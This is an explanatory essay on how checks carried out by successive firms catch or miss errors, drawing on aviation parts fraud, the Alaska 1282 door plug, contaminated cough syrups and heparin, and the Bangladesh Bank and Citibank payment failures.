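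The plan would also remove a second spoken check. When a plane passes from one controller to the next, the pilot normally calls the new controller, and 93% of the pilots in the Kansas City recordings gave their altitude in that call. With text messages, a pilot can acknowledge the change and move to the new frequency without speaking. Lennertz and colleagues report fears that this would cause more planes to lose contact with controllers, but also note that parts of New Zealand, Australia and Canada had used a silent handover successfully for many years. They intended to repeat their analysis about a year after the change, which would let them directly compare errors with and without the spoken checks.

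### AOG Technics

A controller has a few seconds to judge a readback, whereas a mechanic who receives an engine part can stop work and call the manufacturer. AOG Technics, a British parts trader, relied on its customers not making that call. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecuted the case, says in its press release *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* that AOG sold more than 60,000 engine parts between January 2019 and July 2023 with forged release certificates, the documents that guarantee a part is fit to fly.

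The company's director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, altered genuine certificates on his home computer. He also created false shipping records to make it look as if AOG had bought the parts directly from manufacturers such as Safran. Most of the parts were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used commercial aircraft engine. Zamora also invented quality managers and put their signatures on documents sent to customers, which made it look as if more people were checking AOG's work than really were.

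The fraud ended in 2023 after an airline asked Safran whether a part from AOG was authentic. Safran saw that the certificate was fake and told the authorities. British, American and European regulators then issued alerts covering all of AOG's parts, and airlines around the world grounded planes. Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025, and on February 23, 2026, Southwark Crown Court in London sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison.

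The prosecutors' figures are for parts rather than engines. Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* (2026) reports that AOG sold many of the parts in bulk to airlines and repair shops, so the number of parts is a poor guide to how many engines they went into.

The parts sold for £6.9 million, an average of about £115 each. A buyer has little reason to spend an hour confirming the papers for a £115 part. But the Serious Fraud Office estimates that airlines and manufacturers lost more than £39.3 million, or about £655 per part. Each buyer who skipped the call saved its own staff time, but one call could have protected everyone who bought from AOG.

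The call worked because Safran knew which certificates it had issued. A second mechanic reading the same certificate would probably have found nothing wrong with it. Even occasional calls would have seriously threatened the fraud. If buyers had asked the supposed issuer about one forged certificate in 100, chosen at random, the chance of 300 in a row escaping a query would have been about 5%. AOG lasted four and a half years, which suggests that its customers seldom asked.

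### The titanium with false papers

A forged document can also pass through several firms before anyone questions it. *FAA investigating counterfeit titanium in Boeing and Airbus jets* (Walker, 2024) traced a batch of titanium from China to parts in both manufacturers' planes. The account relies partly on anonymous sources, and investigations were still under way when it was published in June 2024.

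| Firm | What it did | What it noticed |
|---|---|---|
| A titanium seller in China | Sold the metal with certificates that an employee had apparently forged | – |
| Turkish Aerospace Industries | Bought the metal in 2019 and sold it to several parts makers | Nothing reported |
| Titanium International Group, Italy | Bought some of the metal in 2019 | In December 2023, that the metal looked unusual and the certificates seemed false |
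| Spirit AeroSystems, US | Used parts made from the metal in sections for Boeing and Airbus planes | That it could not verify the source, which it told both manufacturers in January 2024 |
| Boeing and Airbus | Built planes containing the parts between 2019 and 2023 | Nothing reported before Spirit's warning |

The certificates named Baoji Titanium, an established Chinese supplier, as the source. Baoji later confirmed that it had not supplied the metal and said it had no dealings with the company that sold it. Boeing then reported the problem to the FAA. According to Argus' *FAA, EASA probe Boeing, Airbus Ti parts* (2024), Italy's aviation authority separately notified the European Union's safety agency.

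The chain had at least four firms after the original seller, but to the extent that they all relied on the same certificate, their checks amounted to little more than one. It was a common-cause miss, like the one caused by the pharmacists' faulty reference book. The Italian firm's staff knew what titanium from their usual sources looked like, so they noticed something that wasn't on the paper. The wholesaler's clerk who notices an odd order has the same kind of knowledge. An unnamed supplier also found small corrosion holes in the metal.

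Even so, the Italian firm took about four years to raise the alarm. It told Spirit it hadn't known the papers were forged when it bought the metal. Walker doesn't explain what made it look again.

Testing the metal afterward could reveal only some of the information that the false papers had hidden. According to ABC News' *FAA investigating how titanium parts with falsified records wound up in Boeing*, Spirit removed the suspect parts from production, and its spokesman said that more than 1,000 tests had been done. Spirit found that the titanium was the right grade for aircraft but couldn't confirm that it had been treated by the approved process. The metal passed some tests and failed others. Boeing and Airbus maintained that the planes in service were safe. Spirit's head of quality, Gregg Brown, said that the company's system depended on tracing metal back to the mill, so no test at Spirit's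 factory could fully replace a true certificate.

### Spirit, Boeing and the door plug

Spirit also built the fuselage of the Boeing 737-9 that lost a door plug on January 5, 2024, as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some versions of the plane have an exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the US, found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were already missing when Boeing delivered the plane.

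The events leading to the accident began with a successful check between firms. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the fuselage reached Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, on August 31, 2023. The next day, Boeing's staff found five faulty rivets in the frame beside the door plug. Quik Tek, one of Spirit's suppliers, had installed the rivets, and Spirit had shipped the fuselage with them in place.

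Boeing's inspectors then caught a second mistake. On September 6 a mechanic and a quality inspector, both contractors working for Spirit at Renton, recorded that the rivets had been replaced. Boeing's inspectors found that someone had only painted over them. The mechanic later said he had confused the plane with another one he was working on that day. Spirit then declared the damage acceptable, but Boeing overruled it on September 11.

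#### How the bolts went missing

To replace the rivets, somebody had to remove the four bolts and open the plug. Spirit's records show that its staff in Wichita, Kansas, had installed and verified the bolts on July 28, seven weeks before the removal, so their check could not have caught it.

Boeing's procedure allowed only its own employees to open the plug and required them to create a removal record first. The record would have canceled the earlier approval of the plug and listed the work and inspections needed to restore it. On September 17, someone noted in Boeing's internal message log that a removal would have to be written up. Spirit's staff, who were waiting to do the repair, had no access to that log.

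The plug was open by the morning of September 18. Opening one was an unusual job, and the most experienced member of the door team was on leave that day and the next. Nobody created a removal record, which would have triggered an inspection. After the repair, someone closed the plug without the bolts, and no inspector checked it. No one who gave a statement or interview said they knew who had opened or closed it. Boeing kept security video for only 30 days, so there was no footage to identify them.

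The American television program Good Morning America reported the NTSB's view that even one properly installed bolt could have prevented the plug from separating. The four bolts were therefore redundant, but only against faults that affect one bolt at a time. Workers removed all four in the same job, and nobody looked for them afterward because a record was missing.

#### Would more inspectors have helped?

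The NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow the parts-removal process, rather than to a shortage of inspectors. It also criticized how Boeing had managed its workforce as it became less experienced. Inexperience can weaken a checkpoint even when the checkpoint remains part of the official process.

When inspections depend on records, adding inspectors doesn't help catch errors in work that nobody recorded. Suppose workers record 90% of removals, and an inspector catches 95% of missing bolts when a record calls for an inspection. The factory then catches 85.5% of missing bolts. A second, equally good and independent inspector raises that to only 89.8%, and no number of inspectors can raise it above 90%. If workers recorded 99% of removals, a single inspector would catch 94%.

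More people might still have helped informally, by noticing the fault. A photograph from Boeing shows the plug closed with hardware missing, so at some point the fault was visible to anyone who knew what to look for. The NTSB also found that Boeing had misapplied a different procedure, a partial sign-off for work that moves down the production line unfinished. Using it correctly might have given staff a chance to notice the missing bolts. Neither fact shows that a cut in inspection caused the accident.

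A separate case provides more direct evidence of missing inspections. Walker reports that in April 2024 Boeing told the FAA that it might have skipped required inspections on the wings of some 787 Dreamliners, and that the inspection records might be false. Boeing said it would need to reinspect some of the planes still in production. But this case involved a different model and a different fault, so it can't explain the missing bolts.

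The regulator, the FAA, was another checkpoint. Boeing's parts-removal process had a documented history of compliance problems going back at least ten years, and the FAA had accepted fixes that did not work. According to the NTSB, the FAA's audit planning and record systems could not identify recurring problems. An inspector could therefore catch one lapse without anyone recognizing that similar lapses had happened before.

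Alaska Airlines could not make up for these failures. The plug had moved upward by fractions of an inch during earlier flights, and the NTSB found that a routine preflight inspection would not have detected the movement. Like many final customers, the airline received a finished product that hid the earlier work.

### Errors that never make the news

The AOG and titanium cases are known because somebody noticed. If customers expose two parts traders for forging certificates, newspapers report two frauds, whether ten traders were forging them or 1,000. Such cases can't show how likely an error is to be detected, because they leave out the errors that nobody caught. The readback studies can, because the analysts listened to whole hours of recordings, including the mistakes that passed without comment.

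A famous catch can even be evidence that a check is weak. Suppose AOG had sent its parts in 1,000 shipments and only the last one led a customer to call the manufacturer. Customers' checks would then have caught one bad shipment in 1,000, but the case would still be known as one in which an airline exposed a fraud.

Accident reports have a different bias. The NTSB spent more than a year on the door plug because the missing record led to a hole in a plane. If workers had forgotten the record but put the bolts back, the plane would have flown normally and nobody would have investigated. The report can explain how this error went undetected, but it can't show what share of unrecorded removals lead to an accident, or how many bolts Boeing's inspectors had found missing on other planes.

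None of these cases compares how many errors got through before and after a firm removed a check, so they can't show whether those errors multiply when firms remove checks separately. They do show that downstream firms sometimes catch serious faults, and that several firms can rely on the same false document for years.

Airlines could learn more by checking certificates that nobody suspects. An airline could pick some at random from its files and ask the issuers to confirm them. If it checked 300 and all were genuine, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its certificates were forged. In a store of 60,000 parts with one certificate each, nearly 600 certificates could still be forged.

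## What do medicines show about checks between firms?

A medicine reaches a patient through two chains. In the prescription chain, a doctor writes an order, a pharmacist fills it, and a nurse or the patient measures the dose. In the ingredient chain, chemical makers sell to traders, who sell to the manufacturer of the finished medicine. Researchers have counted errors at each stage of the prescription chain, though mostly inside hospitals. Evidence about the ingredient chain comes largely from mass poisonings, so it omits contaminated batches that nobody noticed.

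### Interception rates in two Boston hospitals

*Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) studied 11 units of two Boston hospitals over six months in 1993. Nurse investigators visited each unit at least once a day, asked the staff about mistakes and read every patient's record. The study counted only errors that had injured a patient or could have done so. It found 334, of which staff had caught 91 (27%) in time.

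| Stage where the error arose | Errors | Caught in time | Not caught, no injury | Not caught, injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's order | 130 | 63 (48%) | 26 | 41 |
| Copying out the order | 40 | 13 (33%) | 25 | 2 |
| Pharmacy | 38 | 13 (34%) | 21 | 4 |
| Giving the drug | 126 | 2 (2%) | 84 | 40 |

Of the errors that were caught, nurses caught 86% and pharmacists 12%. Doctors' errors were the most likely to be caught, but also the most likely to lead to an injury when they weren't. About 61% of their uncaught errors did so, compared with 32% of uncaught errors in giving the drug.

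Patients in these units suffered 247 drug injuries, preventable or not. About 1% were fatal, 12% life-threatening and 30% serious. Reviewers judged that none of the deaths were preventable, but that 42% of the life-threatening and serious injuries were, compared with 18% of the milder ones.

The researchers' counting method makes the last stage look a little worse than it was. If a doctor ordered an overdose and the patient received it, they recorded one error each for the doctor, the pharmacist who filled the order and the nurse who gave the drug. Some of the 126 errors in the bottom row are therefore failures to catch an earlier mistake. But only 55 incidents involved errors at more than one stage, so at least 71 of the 126 arose when the nurse gave the drug. Even if both catches were among those 71, the catch rate would still be under 3%.

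### Why the last step has the least protection

Several people handle a doctor's order before it can harm a patient, but a nurse's mistake at the bedside reaches the patient directly. The difference shows in the Boston figures, where staff caught 35 of the 50 wrong doses that doctors ordered (70%) but only two of the 34 that arose when nurses gave drugs (6%).

Part of that gap may exist because an order is written down, so a colleague can read it later. Nobody can tell by looking at a syringe that it holds too much of the right drug. Nurses also worked alone most of the time, and one hospital had eight types of infusion pump, which made it hard to learn to use them all properly. A second nurse at the bedside adds a checkpoint, though the evidence for such double checks is weak.

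Having more people later in the chain doesn't guarantee that they will catch an error. In one of the Boston hospitals, as many as six people could record a patient's allergies, and staff had to check for allergies at every stage, but about a third of orders for drugs that patients were allergic to still got through. The pharmacy knew only about allergies noted on the order sheet, and the clerk who prepared the sheets rarely wrote them there. Without that note, even a careful pharmacist couldn't catch the error.

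*Incidence and determinants of medication errors and adverse drug events*, a study of hospitalized children in West Ethiopia in 2014, found nearly the opposite pattern from Boston. Staff caught 20 of 235 errors in doctors' orders (9%), but eight of 12 copying errors and 15 of 21 pharmacy errors. People copying out the orders caught 15 of the 20 ordering errors, pharmacists caught five, and the nurses who gave the drugs caught none. The hospitals counted different kinds of error, and the numbers for copying and dispensing are small, but the result suggests that early errors aren't always the most likely to be caught.

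One possible reason is that staff may notice a doctor's error but fail to stop it. Leape and colleagues report that nurses and pharmacists sometimes had trouble finding out which doctor had written an order. If a doctor rebuffed their query, many either didn't know of a procedure for settling the matter or didn't think it worked.

Some errors also arise after the last check. *The epidemiology of adverse drug events and medication errors among psychiatric inpatients*, a Japanese study, found 352 errors that injured patients or could have. Staff intercepted 23 of them, or about 7%. Of all the errors in the study, 39% involved monitoring patients who were already taking a drug, such as failing to change a dose after a worrying test result.

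### Pharmacists and prescriptions from separate practices

All these figures come from hospitals, where doctors, pharmacists and nurses share an employer. Outside a hospital, the patient usually takes the medicine home, so the pharmacist is the last professional to see the prescription and no nurse checks it. In Boston, nurses caught 55 of the doctors' 130 errors and pharmacists caught eight. Without the nurses, as many as 122 errors would have gone through instead of 67, though pharmacists might have caught some of the errors that nurses got to first.

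There is much less evidence about pharmacies that check the work of separate practices. In *Pharmaceutical interventions on prescriptions in Norwegian community and hospital pharmacies*, Vik, Weidemann and colleagues (2020) note that few reports cover how often pharmacists make clinically important interventions for patients in primary care. They analyzed interventions that pharmacists had documented at 11 community pharmacies over three months, and at four hospital pharmacies that serve outpatients. Such records can show how often pharmacists step in, but not what share of errors they catch, because the errors they miss aren't recorded.

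A Chinese study has the same limitation. *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists* covers three months at a women and children's hospital. Pharmacists intercepted more than 500 errors, or 1.9 per 1,000 orders, and 76 of them were severe. The number of errors they missed is unknown.

Estimates of how many prescriptions contain an error don't settle the matter either. According to *Medication-related adverse events in health care*, a review of the research, about 7% do. The Chinese pharmacists found errors in 0.34% of prescriptions. If 7% of the prescriptions they saw had contained errors, they would have caught only about one in 20. But studies define errors differently, and some errors are hard for a pharmacist to recognize, such as a poor choice of drug for an illness the prescription doesn't mention. Another study cited in the Chinese paper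 found errors in 11.7% of electronic prescriptions, about 34 times the Chinese rate. Differences in what researchers count probably explain more of that gap than differences in how carefully doctors prescribe.

To measure a pharmacy's detection probability, a second pharmacist would have to re-examine a random sample of prescriptions, including those the first pharmacist filled without a query. Analysts did something similar for pilots' readbacks by listening to whole hours of tape.

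### How diethylene glycol gets into a syrup

Doctors and pharmacists cannot tell by looking at a bottle of medicine that its contents are poisonous, so someone has to check for poison earlier, in the ingredient supply chain.

Cough and fever syrups often contain propylene glycol, glycerine or sorbitol, which dissolve the drug or sweeten the syrup. Diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, industrial chemicals used in antifreeze and brake fluid, are also clear and sweet, but they can destroy the kidneys. Most countries limit them to 0.1% of a medicine. *Contaminated Medicines and Integrity of the Pharmaceutical Excipients Supply Chain* (2025), a joint report by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) and the World Health Organization (WHO), counts at least 25 poisoning incidents and more than 1,300 reported deaths over about 90 years.

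The substitution often begins with a trader who wants to save money. In 2005 a Chinese manufacturer ordered a ton of propylene glycol from a trader, who bought diethylene glycol instead because it cost half as much. Other sellers supply industrial-grade glycerine or propylene glycol, which can contain far more of the toxic chemicals than the pharmaceutical grade.

The trader then needs a convincing drum. Chemical companies rarely take back their empty steel drums because transporting and cleaning them costs too much. Drums with genuine labels still on them are sold online, and anyone can refill them. Some sellers copy a well-known company's label.

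Buyers also expect a certificate of analysis, which lists a batch's test results beside the permitted limits. According to WHO guidelines, it should name the original manufacturer, give the batch number, and show which results came from testing that batch and which came from testing only some batches at set intervals. Even an accurate certificate may therefore include results from a different batch.

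Traders commonly alter these certificates of analysis (COAs), sometimes to keep a customer rather than to hide a dangerous product. A customer who knows the manufacturer's name could buy directly next time, so the trader replaces that name with their own. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes the US Food and Drug Administration as saying that drug manufacturers often received "a copy of a COA on the letterhead of the distributor".

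In the last step, the drug manufacturer accepts the certificate without testing the ingredient. WHO guidelines let a manufacturer rely on a supplier's certificate instead of full testing, but only if it regularly confirms the supplier's results and audits the supplier. The certificate must be an original, or the manufacturer must have some other assurance that it is authentic. In the poisonings, manufacturers repeatedly skipped these precautions. Many small manufacturers don't own the expensive laboratory equipment needed for the usual test, but an outside laboratory can do it for them.

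### Panama, 2006

The glycerine that poisoned patients in Panama came from a Chinese company that made only industrial grades. A Chinese trader bought it and replaced the maker's name on the certificate with its own, and a Spanish trader then replaced that name with its own. The certificate listed the purity as 99.5%.

A Panamanian broker kept the glycerine for two years, until it had expired, then extended the expiry date without testing it. The broker sold 46 drums of it to a government hospital's factory, which didn't test it either and used it to make 260,000 bottles of cough medicine. The glycerine contained 22% diethylene glycol, 220 times the limit, and the finished medicine contained about 8%. UNODC and WHO report 291 deaths and suspect that the true figure is higher.

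Three traders and a factory handled the glycerine after it left the maker, and each could have tested it. If each test had had only a 50% chance of finding the poison, and the misses had been independent, the poison would have had about a 6% chance of getting past all four. None of them tested it, and all four relied on the same certificate, which was wrong. The names on the certificate changed twice, so a buyer might have thought that a new company was vouching for the glycerine.

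The changes also made the glycerine's certificate harder to verify. An airline exposed AOG's forged certificates by asking Safran about a part, which it could do because it knew who had supposedly made the part. A buyer in Panama who called the company named on the glycerine's certificate would have reached a trader. Only the firm whose name no longer appeared on the certificate knew that the glycerine was industrial grade.

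Much the same thing had happened ten years earlier in Haiti, where about 100 children died. A German broker had replaced a Chinese manufacturer's details on the certificate with its own. One test near the start of a supply route can protect every later buyer. During the investigation into the deaths, someone tested glycerine in Rotterdam that had come by the same route and found the same level of contamination, which prevented further poisonings.

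A firm's small share of the loss can't fully explain why the factory in Panama didn't test the glycerine. The government owned the factory, its social security fund distributed the medicine, and public hospitals treated the victims. The state therefore bore much of the financial cost of the error and had a strong financial reason to pay for a test. The head of the fund's quality control laboratory nevertheless approved the glycerine for use, and a court later sentenced him to 12 months in prison.

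Doctors were the first to notice that something was wrong. Many of the sick had been taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, so investigators initially suspected it. Laboratory tests ruled it out. Investigators then realized that lisinopril often causes a dry cough, and that doctors had prescribed the syrup to treat it. By then more than 60,000 of the 260,000 bottles had gone out, though most had not.

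### The Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan

In 2022 and 2023, contaminated syrups killed children in several countries, and the ways in which the checks failed were not all the same.

The Gambia imported its syrups from an Indian manufacturer, and 66 children died. The manufacturer made these syrups only for export and had no license to sell them in India, so Indian regulators supervised their production lightly. The Gambia had a regulator but no laboratory to test medicines. Each country's checks were therefore weak where the other country might have been relying on them. The manufacturer allegedly bought its propylene glycol from a local supplier, which allegedly got it from one of the world's largest producers. The producer denied supplying either company.

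In Indonesia, a businessman whose company was struggling during the COVID-19 pandemic downloaded a global chemical manufacturer's logo and fraudulently put it on drums of ethylene glycol. A distributor certified the contents as suitable for medicines without testing them. Another distributor bought the drums in good faith and sold them on, and six manufacturers used contaminated ingredients in syrups. About 200 children died. Courts gave ten-year prison sentences to the people who had supplied the false drums and certificates, and two-year sentences to four people at one manufacturer, including its chief executive, for failing to test.

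The six Indonesian manufacturers bought their ingredients separately, so a pharmacist who distrusted one company's syrup could have switched to another's and still dispensed poisonous syrup. A check at any one company would have protected only that company's customers unless the company warned the others. News from abroad helped Indonesian officials, who saw the WHO's alert about The Gambia and contacted doctors there while investigating their own cases.

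In Uzbekistan, 68 people died, most of them children, after taking imported Indian syrups that contained the toxic chemicals at concentrations of 17–31%. The importer had paid a $33,000 bribe so that the people responsible for checking the syrups would not do it. An Uzbek court later convicted 23 people, including 19 officials involved in regulating, registering or testing medicines.

### Coldrif, 2025

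India responded to the export cases by requiring tests on all exported syrups. Coldrif, a cough syrup made by Sresan Pharmaceutical in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, was sold inside India. According to South First, an Indian news site, it killed at least 20 to 23 children in 2025. The Hitavada's *TN Govt completely revokes licence of adulterated cough syrup firm* (2025) reports that officials found 48.6% diethylene glycol in the syrup, nearly 500 times the usual limit.

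Inspectors visited the factory on October 1. South First reported that they recorded 39 critical and 325 major violations and found Sresan using non-pharmaceutical-grade propylene glycol that contained diethylene glycol. The state later canceled the company's license.

Business Standard reports that samples collected in Madhya Pradesh, where most of the children died, tested negative, and that Tamil Nadu found the contamination later, when it tested products at the factory. A laboratory in Madhya Pradesh then found diethylene glycol in batch SR-13, according to an order by the Delhi Drugs Control Department (2025). The earlier samples may have come from other batches, in which case even a sensitive test would have missed the contamination.

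Sresan had held a license since 2011. According to Outlook India's *CDSCO Investigation Exposes Regulatory Lapses In Coldrif Cough Syrup Case*, unnamed sources at India's national regulator said the company had repeatedly broken safety rules, and they blamed the state regulator for failing to enforce them. The two regulators had some reason to blame each other, so this account needs some caution. But in a similar earlier case, a manufacturer whose syrup killed 12 children in Jammu in 2019 had been allowed to continue production after at least 16 warnings about substandard medicines.

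Police also arrested a doctor who had prescribed Coldrif, RAPS reports, while Indian medical groups blamed inadequate testing and oversight. A doctor can reasonably be expected to choose a suitable drug and dose. If both were right, a pharmacist or nurse checking the prescription would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in the medicine itself.

### Was a check removed, or did it never take place?

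The table shows what happened to the checks that might have stopped each poisoning. It includes the Chinese case from 2006, in which a hospital gave patients injections made with the trader's diethylene glycol.

| Case | Reported deaths | Toxic chemicals measured in the medicine | What happened to the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2006 | 14 | – | The manufacturer ran a basic test, ignored inconsistent results and issued a false certificate |
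| Panama, 2006 | 291 | 8% | A laboratory head approved glycerine that nobody had tested |
| The Gambia, 2022 | 66 | – | Nobody tested the ingredient, and the importing country had no laboratory |
| Indonesia, 2022 | About 200 | – | A distributor invented test results, and the manufacturers did not test |
| Uzbekistan, 2022 | 68 | 17–31% | The manufacturer did not test the ingredient, and the importer bribed officials |
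| Coldrif, India, 2025 | 20–23 | 48.6% | The manufacturer used an unsuitable ingredient, and the regulator had let it keep operating |

The cases in China and Uzbekistan come closest to showing the removal of a check. In China, the manufacturer's test indicated a problem, but the company allegedly approved the ingredient anyway to meet its production schedule. In Uzbekistan, bribes disabled a government check. Panama had a laboratory and an approval procedure, but the approval was signed without a test. In The Gambia and Indonesia, nobody ran the ingredient tests that could have prevented the deaths.

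None of these cases shows a firm cutting reviewers who had been catching contaminated drums. Cost still mattered, because tests take time and money, and UNODC and WHO describe manufacturers buying ingredients based on price and availability. A patient faces the same danger whether a company stopped testing or never started. But without an earlier period of proper testing for comparison, these cases can't show how many more errors escape when a firm cuts its checks.

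Pakistan provides some evidence that adding checks helps detect more contaminated medicine. After contaminated Pakistani syrups were found in The Gambia and the Maldives, the country's regulator told manufacturers to test for the toxic chemicals and offered them access to a government laboratory. Detections rose, and between January 2023 and January 2025 the regulator issued 11 recalls or alerts covering 47 medicines from 19 manufacturers. In one investigation, officials posing as customers bought drums labeled propylene glycol that contained 91% ethylene glycol.

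UNODC and WHO know of no deaths from these Pakistani syrups. The two that first raised concern contained less than 2% ethylene glycol, much less than the syrups that killed children in Uzbekistan. Doctors usually notice a poisoning when several children with kidney failure arrive at the same hospital within a short time. A weaker contamination, or a batch spread across a country, might never produce such a cluster. Without the new tests, most of the 47 medicines might have stayed on sale. The rise in detections doesn't show that contamination was becoming more common, since people were looking harder for it.

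### Heparin and the test that could not see

In most of the syrup poisonings, almost any proper test would have caught the contamination. A cheap screening method that the WHO published in 2023 detects the toxic chemicals at 0.2%, and Panama's glycerine contained 110 times that much. The heparin contaminated in 2007 and 2008, by contrast, passed the standard tests then in use.

Heparin is a blood thinner made from pig intestines. Hundreds of patients in the United States had severe reactions to it, including sudden drops in blood pressure, and some died. Investigators traced the reactions to oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheaper substance that someone had mixed into heparin from China. The standard tests at the time mainly measured how well a sample slowed clotting, which this substance also does, so adulterated heparin could pass. Regulators suspected the adulteration was deliberate.

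The standard test did not detect the adulterant in heparin, so a manufacturer could have carefully tested every batch and still released adulterated product. Cutting the number of firms that ran the test from five to one would not have let any more of it through. In Panama, by contrast, a single real test could have saved hundreds of lives.

Scientists found the adulterant with methods that examine the molecules themselves, such as nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy. If one firm had used such a method with a 95% chance of detecting the adulterant, only 5% of contaminated batches would have escaped detection, no matter how many other firms kept using the old test.

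## What does finance show about checks between firms?

An international payment often passes through several banks, and any of them can hold it and ask a question. Banks record when they send and receive messages, so investigators can often work out who could have stopped a bad payment and how long they had. In February 2016, thieves ordered transfers of nearly $1 billion from the account of Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million.

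### The Bangladesh Bank theft

Bangladesh's central bank, Bangladesh Bank, holds dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) and sends it payment orders through SWIFT, a messaging system for banks. According to The Daily Star's *How NY Fed fumbled over BB fund heist*, a reprint of a Reuters investigation, hackers obtained the credentials of a SWIFT operator at Bangladesh Bank and logged in several times as a test. Late in the evening on Thursday, February 4, before the Bangladeshi weekend, they began sending orders to the New York Fed, which received 35 in about four hours.

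The hackers' orders were unusual for Bangladesh Bank. In the eight months to January, the bank had sent 285 orders, none of them to an individual. The hackers sent about a month's worth in one day, and most of the payees were individuals. Someone who handled the account regularly might have found that strange, but most orders at the New York Fed went through without anyone reading them. Its staff usually looked for odd patterns the day after a payment request.

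The first check, SWIFT's authentication, confirmed that the orders came with valid credentials. The New York Fed then rejected all 35 orders because they didn't name the correspondent banks, the next banks in the payment chain. This check worked, but it also showed the thieves what was missing, and they sent the orders again with the names added.

This time five orders, worth $101 million, went through automatically. The New York Fed held the other 30, which were worth $850 million according to *Bangladesh Bank Says the New York Fed Had a 'Major Lapse'* (Hackett, 2016). This was partly luck. The address of a Philippine bank in the orders included the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company on a US sanctions list for Iran, so staff looked at the orders more closely.

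| Check | Result | Software, person or luck |
|---|---|---|
| SWIFT authentication | Accepted the orders | Software |
| New York Fed, first attempt | Rejected all 35 for formatting | Routine rules, though it is unclear whether staff or software applied them |
| New York Fed, second attempt | Paid five, worth $101 million | Software |
| New York Fed, sanctions review | Held 30, worth $850 million | Staff, helped by a chance match with "Jupiter" |
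| New York Fed, query to Bangladesh Bank | Got no answer | Staff |
| Banks handling the Sri Lankan payment | Recovered $20 million | Staff, perhaps helped by a spelling mistake |
| Rizal Commercial Banking Corp, Philippines | Let $81 million leave | Unclear |

One of the five payments, for $20 million, was meant for a Sri Lankan organization called the Shalika Foundation, which was not on the country's list of registered non-profits. The thieves had misspelled "foundation" as "fandation", and a bank on the route asked about it. The other four payments went to accounts at Rizal Commercial Banking Corp and from there into casinos. Reuters (2016) reported that the Philippine central bank fined Rizal a record 1 billion pesos, or $21 million, which is equal to about a quarter of the stolen money.

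#### Conflicting accounts

Officials disagree about why the New York Fed held the 30 orders. The New York Fed said it had flagged them for a sanctions review and only later considered them potentially fraudulent (Bentley, *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million*, 2016). But Bangladeshi officials said the number of orders and the private payees had made the New York Fed suspicious (Reuters, *How a Typo Helped Stop a $1 Billion Bank Heist*, 2016).

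Both accounts may be partly true. Staff were worried enough about 12 of the orders to message Bangladesh Bank that Thursday, pointing out that the payees were individuals. The full manual review, in which the name "Jupiter" alarmed staff, began on Friday.

The New York Fed held back about 89% of the money in the resubmitted orders. If it did so because staff were suspicious, they might do as well against another theft. But if the match with "Jupiter" was responsible, the next thieves could get everything through by using a bank with a different address.

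Accounts of the Sri Lankan payment also conflict. The Irish Times' *Hacker's spelling mistake hampers billion dollar heist* quotes a Bangladeshi official as saying that Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, noticed the misspelling and asked Bangladesh Bank about it. An official at Pan Asia Banking Corp in Sri Lanka said that his bank had first checked with Deutsche Bank because the payment was so large for a country like Sri Lanka. Deutsche Bank declined to comment. In both accounts, someone at another bank questioned a payment that the New York Fed had already approved.

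#### Why so many checks failed together

SWIFT and the New York Fed both relied on Bangladesh Bank's credentials, so the thieves who stole them got past both checks at once. This was a common-cause miss, like the one caused by the forged certificate that accompanied the titanium. The credentials were also poorly protected. A Bangladeshi police official said the bank had no firewall and had connected computers to SWIFT through second-hand $10 switches.

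The New York Fed's query failed because it depended on the same system the hackers had compromised. They had sabotaged the bank's computers to block incoming messages, and the query reached Bangladesh at nearly 4 a.m. on the weekend, when nobody was there to answer. A query between firms needs a contact route that an intruder at one of them can't control. The New York Fed later set up a 24-hour hotline for its roughly 250 account holders.

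Reuters reported that Richard Dzina, a New York Fed executive, said its staff had "acted properly" because the hackers had valid credentials. That is a reasonable defense of the individual employees, who seem to have followed the procedure, but a weaker defense of the procedure itself. *Before massive Bangladesh heist, New York Fed feared such cyber attacks* (Spicer and Finkle, 2016) reports that the New York Fed's security officials had in earlier years considered the possibility of an attack through a foreign central bank and judged it unlikely.

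The two banks also disagreed about whose job it was to catch the fraud. The New York Fed said its clients and SWIFT were mainly responsible for preventing unauthorized transfers. Bangladesh Bank, in an internal document, accused the New York Fed of a "major lapse" and considered suing. The stolen money came out of Bangladesh Bank's account, so unless a court ordered compensation, the damage to the New York Fed was mainly to its reputation.

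The theft shows that checks at several firms can stop most of a fraud by value and still offer little protection against the next one. It doesn't show that anyone had removed a check to save money. The New York Fed had only about ten people processing such payments, who might review hundreds by hand in a day, but it isn't clear from published accounts whether there had once been more.

### Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders

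At Citibank in August 2020, three people approved a payment of nearly $1 billion that the bank didn't mean to make. Citibank handled a loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company, and passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On August 11, it meant to send the lenders only interest. To do this in Flexcube, the bank's software, an employee had to redirect the principal (the sum Revlon had borrowed) into an internal account.

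To redirect the principal, the employee had to tick three boxes, labeled "FRONT", "FUND" and "PRINCIPAL". According to the 2022 appeal in *In re Citibank*, the employee ticked only the last one, and neither of the two supervisors who had to verify the transaction noticed. Flexcube then paid the principal to the lenders with Citibank's own money.

Some of the three approvers worked for an outside contractor, so the approvals crossed a boundary between firms. But all three misread the software in the same way, believing that one box was enough. Three independent reviewers who each catch 80% of errors would together miss one in 125, but when all three share a misreading, the second and third approvals add no protection against the resulting error, however carefully they check the screen.

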